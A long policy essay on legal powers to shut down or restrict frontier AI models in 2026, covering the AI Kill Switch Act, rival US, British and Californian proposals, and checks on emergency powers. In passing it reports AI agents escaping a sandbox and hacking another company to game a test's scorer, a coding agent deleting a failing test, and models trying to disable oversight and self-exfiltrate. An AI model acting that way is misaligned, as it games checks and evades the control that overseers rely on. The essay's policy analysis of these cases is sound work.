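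Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2022 article, *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers*, found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had expected stronger emergency powers to help governments cope with disasters. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Selection is less of a problem here, since a leader cannot choose when an earthquake happens. But countries with weak institutions may both write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions and build less safely, which could produce the same pattern.

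All of these studies concern general emergency powers, which often let a government suspend rights, censor the press or deploy troops. A power to stop one company's model is much narrower. The findings are a reason for caution about such a power, but the 59% figure does not measure its risk.

### The critics and the problem of improvisation

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) argues that fear of AI catastrophe threatens to make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs. The Pentagon dispute supports both this argument and Frazier and Klaassen's warning about unclear grounds for using kill switches. Officials threatened to use an emergency law and applied a security law to settle a disagreement over contract terms, although no AI system had gone out of control.

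Another objection, made by the Cato Institute, is that Congress would probably vote the necessary powers quickly in a genuine emergency. It authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But OpenAI's agents needed less than two days to reach Hugging Face's source code, so even that pace could be too slow.

Defenders of standby authority reply that officials do not wait for Congress but use whatever law is available, which may suit the purpose badly. The best evidence is the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, including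 Americans.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. No independent body had to decide who was right before the order took effect.

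It was also unclear whether the law applied. A Harvard Law Review essay says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The government lifted the ban after several weeks. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, the ban had hurt the people who defend computer systems during that time. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that the main failure was the lack of any trusted process for testing the government's claim, even if the claim was sound.

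A dedicated power could have provided such a process. Amodei had proposed one a few days earlier that would let the government block a model if outside assessors found it unacceptably dangerous, and would include protection against political favouritism. Even the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes emergency powers, objected the day after the letter that government by ad hoc executive action violates the rule of law, which requires officials to publish the rules in advance.

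But the improvisation argument assumes that officials who have a suitable written power will stop stretching unsuitable ones, and Goitein's evidence counts against this. Trump had 137 written emergency powers and still claimed others that did not exist. In August 2025, for example, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of Washington's police past a 30-day legal limit, although none of the 137 covers the police. A dedicated AI power would replace improvisation only if Congress also prevented officials from stretching other powers, or if officials found the new one so much easier that they stopped using the others.

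### The hedge as a calculation

The argument can be written as a comparison of two yearly averages. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a crisis in which the power would help, and *H* the harm that it would then avoid. Let *q* be the yearly chance that officials misuse the power, and *M* the harm that this would do. The power is worth having if:

*p* × *H* > *q* × *M*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 1% chance of a crisis in which a standby power would avoid $50 billion of harm, and a 5% chance of a misuse that costs $5 billion. The expected benefit is $500 million a year and the expected cost is $250 million, so the power is worth having. The two would be equal if the chance of a crisis fell to 0.5% or the chance of misuse rose to 10%.

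Over 20 years, these numbers give a 64% chance of at least one misuse and an 18% chance of at least one crisis. Anyone who calls the power a safe hedge should be able to accept that a legislature could be right to enact it and still be much more likely to see officials abuse it than to need it.

The sum so far assumes that officials without the power would do nothing. Suppose instead that they could improvise and avoid $30 billion of the $50 billion anyway. The written power then adds only $20 billion. Its effect on misuse depends on whether officials give up improvising. Suppose they already misuse other laws against AI companies with a 3% yearly chance, again at $5 billion each time, and that the new power either replaces this or adds to it:

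| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net | Break-even chance of crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cannot improvise | $500 million | $250 million | +$250 million | 0.5% |
| They can, and the new power replaces improvised ones | $200 million | $100 million | +$100 million | 0.5% |
| They can, and the new power adds to improvised ones | $200 million | $250 million | –$50 million | 1.25% |

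In the middle row, the cost is the $250 million of expected misuse of the new power minus the $150 million of improvised misuse it prevents. The last row differs only in assuming that the new power adds to the old ones instead of replacing them. In the tariff and Anthropic cases, the government lost under one law and carried on under another, which makes the last row more realistic than supporters usually assume.

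Extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in the table. If the power could avert a $5 trillion catastrophe, a 0.005% yearly chance of that catastrophe would justify it under the first set of assumptions. If misuse could cost as much as the tariffs (about $130 billion, at $1,000 per household), the break-even chance of a $50 billion crisis would rise to 13% a year. Power over AI models alone should do less damage than power over all foreign trade. But a government could also use it to punish a critic or favour a rival company, and a dollar figure captures little of the harm this would do to democracy.

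Legislators cannot do much about *p*. They have more influence over *q* and *M*, because a power that reaches fewer systems for less time does less damage when officials misuse it. But the same limits can reduce *H* if they exclude the emergency that actually happens.

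## Drafting a power to shut down or restrict an AI system

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, is the main American attempt to write such limits into law. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill between the November election and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

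A law that creates this power must set out which companies and models it covers, what triggers it, who decides, what they can order, what capabilities companies must have in place beforehand, and what happens if a company refuses. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) addresses all of these questions in 15 pages, and how broadly it applies often depends on two or three words.

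### Which companies and models the Act covers

A model is "covered technology" if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a model, or a system that incorporates one;
- it offers the model to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
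- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

Which models the cost threshold covers depends on the price of computing. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, a model that took 60 million chip-hours to train would cost $120 million and be covered. If the price halved, the same model would cost $60 million and could fall outside the Act, though it would be just as dangerous. The 2023 executive order avoided this problem by counting computing operations, but a fixed count misses capable models trained with fewer operations.

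The words "such technology" are a bigger problem because they are ambiguous. If they mean large models in general, the Act covers the leading developers and everything they run. If they mean the particular model, no company would be covered for a model released in March 2026 until 2027 at the earliest, because that model earned nothing in 2025. This reading would defeat the Act's purpose, since the newest models are likely to be the most dangerous. Writing "any covered technology" instead would remove the ambiguity.

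The Secretary of Homeland Security could also fix the problem by rule. Acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the secretary must update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The same power would let a later secretary extend the Act to much smaller companies without a vote in Congress. The secretary could not remove the exemption for organisations that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

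Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill doesn't let CISA do this. Officials could change who is covered but not what triggers an order, which is sensible if the worry is that they might misuse their power.

### What counts as an incident

Officials can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

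- **Obstruction:** someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered model.
- **Harm:** the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- **Concealment:** the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

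The figures that press coverage tends to quote, 10 deaths and $100 million, apply only to the second form. Loss of control requires no damage. The bill lists examples, such as a model changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission, but the list is not exhaustive. A coding agent that is told to fix a program but instead deletes the test that reveals the fault has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Read literally, the bill would let the secretary issue an order in response, even though the incident is a nuisance rather than an emergency.

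### Harm that has occurred and harm that might

The secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. The sponsors describe a broader power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) refers to orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico report posted on Lieu's website, refers to models the government "deems too dangerous". The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in a passage about the technical abilities that companies might have to maintain, which doesn't affect when officials can issue an order.

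How much this matters depends on the emergency. If a model escaped control, the early signs would count as covered incidents, so officials could act before anyone was hurt. If a criminal could use a model to design a pathogen, officials might have to wait to act until ten people had died. Even then, lawyers could argue over whether the model had done something unintended or had followed its user's instructions.

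The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it probably would not have applied in that case. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Nobody had died, and the model had done what its users asked. Officials would still have needed export law to restrict it, which weakens the argument that a dedicated power would end improvisation.

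Britain's Civil Contingencies Act covers an emergency that "is about to occur". Congress could borrow those words, but it would be safer to apply them only to deaths and large-scale damage. If they also applied to loss of control, as defined, officials could act on a prediction that a model was about to pursue an unintended goal, and someone could predict that of almost any model.

### Who decides

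The secretary decides, acting through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Involving these officials makes sense because CISA knows how attacks spread through networks, Commerce includes the standards agency NIST, and the intelligence director may know whether a foreign state is involved. But neither official consulted can veto the order. The bill sets no standard of evidence, gives the company no right to be heard first and involves no outside assessor. The company can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

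The Act would therefore still lack an independent check on the government's claim, the problem that the Fable 5 dispute exposed. A drafter could largely fix this by requiring a written technical finding from a body that tests models, and allowing the finding to come after a short delay if the danger is immediate.

The bill's investigative powers are easier to defend. The secretary could demand documents and testimony without first establishing that an incident had occurred. British officials have no such power before an emergency, and mistakenly demanding evidence does less damage than mistakenly ordering a shutdown.

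### What officials can order and what companies must prepare

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It can require the company to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, shut the model down, or take other actions not listed. The company must also preserve the weights and activity records, so it couldn't delete the model, which investigators would need to examine. It must tell users about the order where practicable and confirm that it has complied.

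The list does not include halting training, a step OpenAI took in July. The government could argue that an order to stop training is proportionate, but a drafter who wants that power should name it. The bill also does not define "shut down".

CISA would have to require companies to maintain the ability to take all the listed actions. It would only have to consider requiring gentler ones:

- slowing inference, or reducing users' access or computing power;
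- disabling a particular capability;
- suspending the model;
- moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

Lieu's office describes the ability to throttle a model as a requirement, but the bill's text would let CISA leave it out, which would give officials fewer alternatives to a full shutdown. The ability to fall back on an earlier version could matter most to a hospital or power company that relies on the model. The bill requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes these rules, but does not require the secretary to do so when issuing an order. It should, because the danger of cutting off a hospital depends on the circumstances when the order is issued.

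The rules are due 90 days after enactment, but CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut down a model are not due until 180 days after, so companies might have to build the switch three months before they see the official guidance. The bill provides for an audit after an order but does not require regular tests beforehand, so a switch could first be tested in an emergency.

### Penalties

Under the Act, a company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. A company with $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day. If more than $20 million of that came from the model covered by the order, paying the maximum penalty would cost less than stopping. Setting the penalty as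 a percentage of turnover, as the EU does in its AI Act, would work better across companies of different sizes.

The secretary can impose penalties only after notice and a hearing, so penalties can deter a refusal to comply but cannot end one the same day. To end it that quickly, the attorney general would have to go to court. The Act gives officials no power to enter a data centre and turn off the machines.

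It also excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a flaw in a report but does not suit emergencies. If a company's kill switch failed during a crisis, the company could argue that it had a month to repair it.

### Would the Act have covered the July 2026 incident?

OpenAI earns billions of dollars selling access to large models, so it would be a covered entity unless a court read "such technology" to mean each model separately. Without anyone intending it, OpenAI's agents broke into another company to learn how a test was scored. Nothing suggests that the damage approached $100 million, but an incident can count as loss of control without causing any damage.

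The incident may not qualify under the bill, which requires an incident to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that it happened "during an internal evaluation". *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) summarised the bill as exempting incidents that occur during red-teaming.

The government would point to the Act's definition of red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. The agents were no longer in a controlled environment once they had left the sandbox, and Hugging Face's servers had never been part of the test.

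OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. If red-teaming means structured testing that meets all those conditions, "other structured testing" must include tests that fail at least one, such as the requirement for a controlled environment. ExploitGym was structured in any ordinary sense, because it had set tasks and an automated scorer.

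A court could rule for either side, because the wording slightly favours OpenAI but the purpose of the Act favours the government. The sponsors said the bill addresses this incident, but they drafted it before the breach became public, so they probably did not write the exclusion with the breach in mind.

Even if the government had won that argument, an order could not have come before 20 July, so at most it might have sped up a shutdown that was already under way. The duty to report an incident within 15 days might have mattered more. An OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet around 26 May. If that counted as the company becoming aware of an incident, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

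Deleting the exclusion altogether might lead developers to test less, if every dangerous behaviour they found exposed them to a shutdown order. Tests are supposed to find such behaviour. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says in the sponsors' announcement that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A better exclusion would cover only conduct whose effects stay inside the controlled environment, so it would have stopped covering OpenAI's agents when they reached the internet.

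### Unreleased models and public weights

Suppose a developer uses a new model only inside the company, to write code and run experiments, and the model copies itself to a rented server. This use is not a test, so the testing exclusion does not apply. If the developer sells other large models, the Act covers it on the broader reading of "such technology". If the developer has investors but no product, the Act does not cover it on either reading, because it offers nothing to third parties and earns no revenue.

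At least one model involved in the July incident was a pre-release model, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as one too. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047 (the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), avoided the problem by attaching its duties to training. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a term the bill defined. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

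A shutdown power is harder to apply to models with public weights. A developer that publishes its weights and does not host the model is probably not a covered entity, because a free download is not much like a hosted service and brings in no direct revenue. A large cloud company that runs the model for customers might be covered, in which case officials could order it to stop. The order would not apply to smaller hosts or to anyone running a copy at home.

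For a covered developer that also publishes its weights, the duty to be able to "stop inference" could mean two things. If it applies only to inference on the developer's own machines, it does nothing about the other copies. If it applies to all inference, no developer that has published its weights can comply, so the Act amounts to a ban on publishing them. CISA must take account of how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, so an agency rule could end up settling a question this large. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued from a different kind of case, unauthorised hacks by "closed-weight models", which the Act suits much better.

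### Rival proposals

| Proposal | Who must be able to act | When government can order a shutdown | Unreleased model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that operate models and sell access | After a covered incident | Only if the company sells other models, and even then unclear | Only copies run by covered companies |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models | Never; the company decides | Apparently not | Unclear |
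| British amendment NC12 | Data centre operators | When an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | No | Widely available copies in British data centres |
| California report | Frontier developers | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | Not settled | Not settled |

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the AI company in control of the shutdown switch. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would apply to search engines and medical software, and instead proposed a committee to study the risks.

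Kennedy's approach doesn't use orders, so officials can't misuse them. But it assumes that a company with a working switch will use it, and OpenAI let its tests continue after two alerts.

Other senators want to act before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Approval before release could prevent a dispute like the one over Fable 5, but it would not stop a model that escapes during development, which on-site evaluators might at least notice. The prospects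 for all these bills are uncertain. In September, senators told reporters that the Kennedy and Sanders bills and a safety bill from Josh Hawley were not moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

In Britain, Sobel's amendment NC12 targets data centres instead of developers, so it does not matter who made the model or where that company is based. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk to human life, essential services or national security. They could therefore act before a catastrophe, but only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise had already happened.

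The amendment, as published by the UK Parliament, also goes further than the American bill on preparation and enforcement. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, maintain secure communications with ministers and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime, and officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The High Court could order compensation.

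But the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, who said it would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. As drafted, the amendment would not help in that case unless the developer had already made the system widely available. It also might not cover a criminal who rents servers to run a private model.

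The government did not endorse the amendment. Narayan later argued that ordinary good security would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. That supports putting security first, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a last-resort power, which is meant for cases where security has failed.

**California.** On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models that an independent organisation would continually verify, and widening the definition of reportable incidents to include loss of control. It worked with four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

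The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report, adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The recommendations are not yet in a bill. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". A federal law that overrode state AI rules could still block the proposals.

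Refusal is an attractive condition for using the power because officials can establish it quickly and it leaves cooperative companies alone. But it would not have been met after OpenAI's early alerts, because nobody outside the company had asked it to stop. The condition should therefore also cover a company that is unable to act or too slow, much as Australia's infrastructure law covers companies that are "unwilling or unable".

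A company's refusal of a government demand also should not be enough on its own to trigger the power. The demand that Anthropic refused in February 2026, for example, was about contract terms. Unless the law separately defines the danger that must exist, an official could make a shutdown possible by demanding something the company was bound to reject.

### Precise and broad triggers

A precise trigger addresses Klaassen and Frazier's complaint about unclear grounds, because companies know when the power can be used and a judge can check whether officials met the conditions. But the figures for a numerical trigger may be unavailable when officials need them. If an AI agent shut down part of the power grid, it could take weeks to establish whether the damage had passed $100 million, and officials would have to guess or wait.

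A broad trigger can cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, but a drafter should assume that officials and judges will read every word as broadly as possible, as the appeals court did with "manipulate" in the Anthropic case. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" can be read at least as broadly.

Under the invented figures in the hedge calculation (a yearly benefit of $500 million against $250 million of misuse), a narrower trigger that halved the misuse would save $125 million. It would be worth adopting if it excluded less than a quarter of the expected benefit. A drafter who expects the worst emergencies to fall outside the definitions should therefore accept a broader trigger than one who mainly fears misuse.

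The choice is easier if the law does not use one trigger for every measure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a single finding makes everything from suspending one account to a full shutdown available, and only the word "proportionate" separates them. A law could instead ask for stronger evidence as the measures become more severe:

| What officials must show | What they could order |
|---|---|
| The model has evaded its developer's controls, or someone has found a way round its safeguards that could plausibly cause mass harm | Preserve records, slow the model, or suspend particular accounts or capabilities |
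| The model is acting on other people's computers without permission, and the company has not stopped it | Stop all inference and training of that model |
| Many deaths or the loss of essential services have occurred or are imminent, and lesser measures would fail or take too long | Shut down related models or whole data centres |

Under this scheme, the coding agent that deleted a test would not trigger any emergency power unless it had evaded a safety control. The claim about Fable 5 could have justified restricting the model's hacking abilities while someone checked the evidence, but not cutting off every user. OpenAI's agents would have met the second condition as soon as they entered Hugging Face's systems, if the company had not already stopped them.

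Officials would need to be able to go straight to the second or third level, because a model that is copying itself would continue to do so while they tried to slow it down. The first level's conditions are the easiest to meet, so officials would probably use it most often. A government that wanted to harass a developer could do considerable damage by repeatedly suspending its best customers.

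## Time limits, court review and other checks on the power

An official can misjudge the facts or pretend that they meet the trigger, however carefully it is defined. The remaining protection comes from rules on how long an order lasts, who can end it and what the government owes if it was wrong. Most of these rules take time, and all have weaknesses.

### Automatic expiry and renewal

A sunset ends an emergency order without anyone having to act, and it doesn't hinder the response at the start of an emergency. But if the danger persists and the people who must renew the order can't agree, the order lapses when it may still be needed.

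Officials can get around a sunset clause by issuing a new order on the same facts, and legislators can undermine it by renewing the power out of habit, as Congress did with Nixon's price-control law. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) gives Israel as an extreme example. A state of emergency there can last no more than a year, but a simple majority in parliament can renew it indefinitely, and the country had by then been under one since its creation.

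Ackerman's solution is a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two if it is not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Each two-month extension after that would need 60%, then 70%, then 80% of the votes. In the US Senate, 21 members could end an emergency after about six months.

Ackerman expects a president who foresees those votes to use the power mildly from the start. Legislators afraid of looking weak could vote yes at first and no later. The required share of votes would fall only gradually after an emergency ended, so a president could not reset it by declaring another emergency.

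Bruce Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator" would require growing majorities in Congress to renew emergency powers, reaching 80% after about six months. He designed it for terrorist attacks, after which police may detain many innocent people and the need to do so fades. An AI emergency may not fade, because a model that can evade its developer's controls is as dangerous after six months as on the first day. Yet 21 senators could then end the emergency restrictions on it by voting against renewal. Congress could use the six months to pass an ordinary law about the model, which would not need an 80% vote. The escalator would also probably need a constitutional amendment to bind Congress, because each chamber can change its own rules.

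### How Congress lost its check on national emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers but no presidential signature. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* explains that any member could bring such a resolution to the floor through a fast procedure. Congress gave the president broad powers on the understanding that it could easily take them back.

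The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives, acting alone as the statute allowed, voted to reverse the decision. The Court held that Congress can change the legal rights of people outside the legislature only by passing a law, which requires approval by both chambers and presentation to the president.

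Hundreds of statutes contained similar legislative vetoes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), courts have generally struck out the veto and left the rest of the statute in place. Presidents therefore kept powers that Congress might never have granted without the veto. If a statute let a congressional committee cancel AI shutdown orders, courts could likewise strike out the committee's veto and leave the shutdown power in place.

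In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto, instead of a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot. This made it harder for Congress to end an emergency that the president wants to continue. If every member votes, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended one under the original Act, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, was therefore wrong to argue that Congress and a president who disagreed would reach the same impasse under either kind of resolution.

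The Act's other safeguards have also worked badly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a committee has 15 days to act on a resolution to end an emergency and the full chamber has three more to vote, but nothing enforces these deadlines. In 2019 the House suspended the fast procedure for further resolutions against the border-wall emergency. The Act also says that each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on every emergency every six months. A Senate committee met twice for this purpose during the Iran emergency declared in 1979, but the researchers found no public record of another such meeting until 2005 at the earliest. By February 2025 members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only the one on COVID-19 had become law.

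Congress was supposed to check these powers but has done virtually nothing to check them since *Chadha*. The Niskanen Center concludes that there have been virtually no checks of any kind since then, which is too strong because the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. On 5 November 2026, 51 national emergencies were in effect.

### What the reform bills would change

Most reformers want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), which Representative Chip Roy introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a law approving it, and would require another such law every year to continue it. Members could approve some of the powers the president had claimed and strike out others. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could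 not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of the term.

Roy's bill exempts emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most sanctions and the 2025 tariffs. Two other House bills have been in committee since 2025. The *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* has the same 30-day limit (CongressDocket, 2025), and the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* would end every emergency after five years (CongressDocket, 2025).

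The law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver would let emergency powers last only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session. They would let sanctions last 30 or 60 days and let judges decide whether a threat is "unusual and extraordinary", according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

The three bills would do little to limit AI orders, because they apply only when the president declares a national emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act requires no declaration, and neither did the export controls that officials used against Fable 5 or the procurement law they used against Anthropic. Limits on an AI power therefore have to be in the law that creates it.

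Congress is poorly suited to renewing an order against a single company. In *Chadha*, Justice Lewis Powell objected that the House had acted like a court by deciding the rights of specific people. A vote to keep one developer's model switched off would invite a similar objection, although an appeals court upheld the 2017 law that banned Kaspersky's software from federal systems by name. Courts are better placed than Congress to decide whether the evidence against one model still holds, while Congress is better placed to decide whether the country needs an emergency regime at all.

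### Separating the decision from its use

In the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask the two consuls to appoint a dictator for up to six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so consuls had a reason to resist unless the crisis was real. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three centuries, none of whom exceeded the term. But the office then went unused for 120 years until Sulla revived it in 82 BC without the time limit, and Julius Caesar later held it for life.

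In an AI law, the equivalent is a finding from an independent technical body. The finding might take hours or a couple of days, depending on how quickly the body could examine the model. The body would have little independence from the minister if the minister could dismiss its members.

### Court review before or after an order

Courts can review an order before it is issued, as they do with a search warrant. A judge can rule within hours, but officials must first assemble evidence while the danger continues. Review afterwards doesn't delay the order, but in the tariff and Canadian cases the courts ruled long after the government had done the damage.

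American surveillance law lets the attorney general authorise surveillance of suspected foreign agents immediately in an emergency, but requires an application to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side and has refused very few applications. If the same procedure applied to AI emergencies, the developer would know about the order and could argue against it, which should make the review more demanding.

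Judges also tend to defer to the government early in a crisis. Ackerman's example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. He therefore treats courts as a backstop for political checks. Braver and Somin want "strong, nondeferential judicial review" alongside new legislation, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). A statute can help by requiring judges to weigh the evidence themselves, but they would need the technical body's report because they lack expertise in AI.

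### Reasons, compensation and forbidden purposes

Officials who must publish their reasons have to commit to an account that others can test. Writing a page of reasons takes perhaps an hour. The requirement usually fails because officials keep their reasons secret. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of a model's flaw could help attackers. Ackerman would give opposition legislators a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document, and let them decide what to publish.

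Compensation makes the government pay for its mistakes. American companies would have trouble getting it unless the law specifically provided for it, as the gold-mine owners discovered in 1958. It also often comes too late to deter anyone. Congress compensated the Japanese American detainees in 1988, 44 years after *Korematsu*. The prospect of paying could also make officials hesitate in a real emergency, since a wrongful 14-day order against a model earning $10 million a day would cost $140 million in lost revenue alone. Officials would hesitate less if the government paid only when they had lacked good evidence at the time.

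A ban on using the powers for improper purposes does not delay emergency action, but motives are hard to prove. A ban that mentioned only speech would not have helped Anthropic in the Washington appeals court, which attributed the designation to a refused contract term. A useful ban must therefore cover procurement disputes too. It must also allow orders against a model that explains how to make a pathogen, because a developer might otherwise defend those instructions as speech.

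### Do legal limits work?

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that legislatures and courts lack the information and speed to control a president in a crisis, and that the main constraints are public opinion and elections. In *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011), Vermeule criticized Ackerman's scheme in particular. He argued that if legislators are too frightened or partisan to resist a president, they are unlikely to adopt rules that force them to, or to keep those rules when it matters.

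Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet reject emergency rules for a different reason. In Ackerman's account, they propose that officials who must break the law in a crisis do so openly and seek forgiveness afterwards, which would keep bad precedents out of the law. Ackerman thinks that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may not stop. He also concedes that creating a new emergency procedure, as he proposes, risks leading officials to use it for middling crises.

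The record partly supports Posner and Vermeule's argument. Canada's government ended its 2022 emergency after nine days, almost two years before a court ruled on it. But a judge blocked one of the two Anthropic designations within weeks. The argument is a reason to favour checks that inform the public or take effect automatically over checks that depend on a legislature willing to oppose the government.

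### Review in the AI bills

| Check | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | None | None |
| Legislature | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate but no vote |
| Independent finding | None | None |
| Court | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | High Court, if officials take enforcement action |
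| Public reasons | Not required | In the report to Parliament |
| Compensation | None | High Court can order it after enforcement action |
| Ban on improper purposes | None | None |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The same official would find the facts, issue the order, hear the first appeal, audit compliance and impose the penalties.

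The company can petition the D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation. That court usually won't hear a party that is still asking an agency to reconsider, so a company that uses the first appeal may have to wait up to a week after the order before it can ask judges to pause it. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no standard for how far judges should defer to the secretary. It gives hospitals and other customers no right of appeal.

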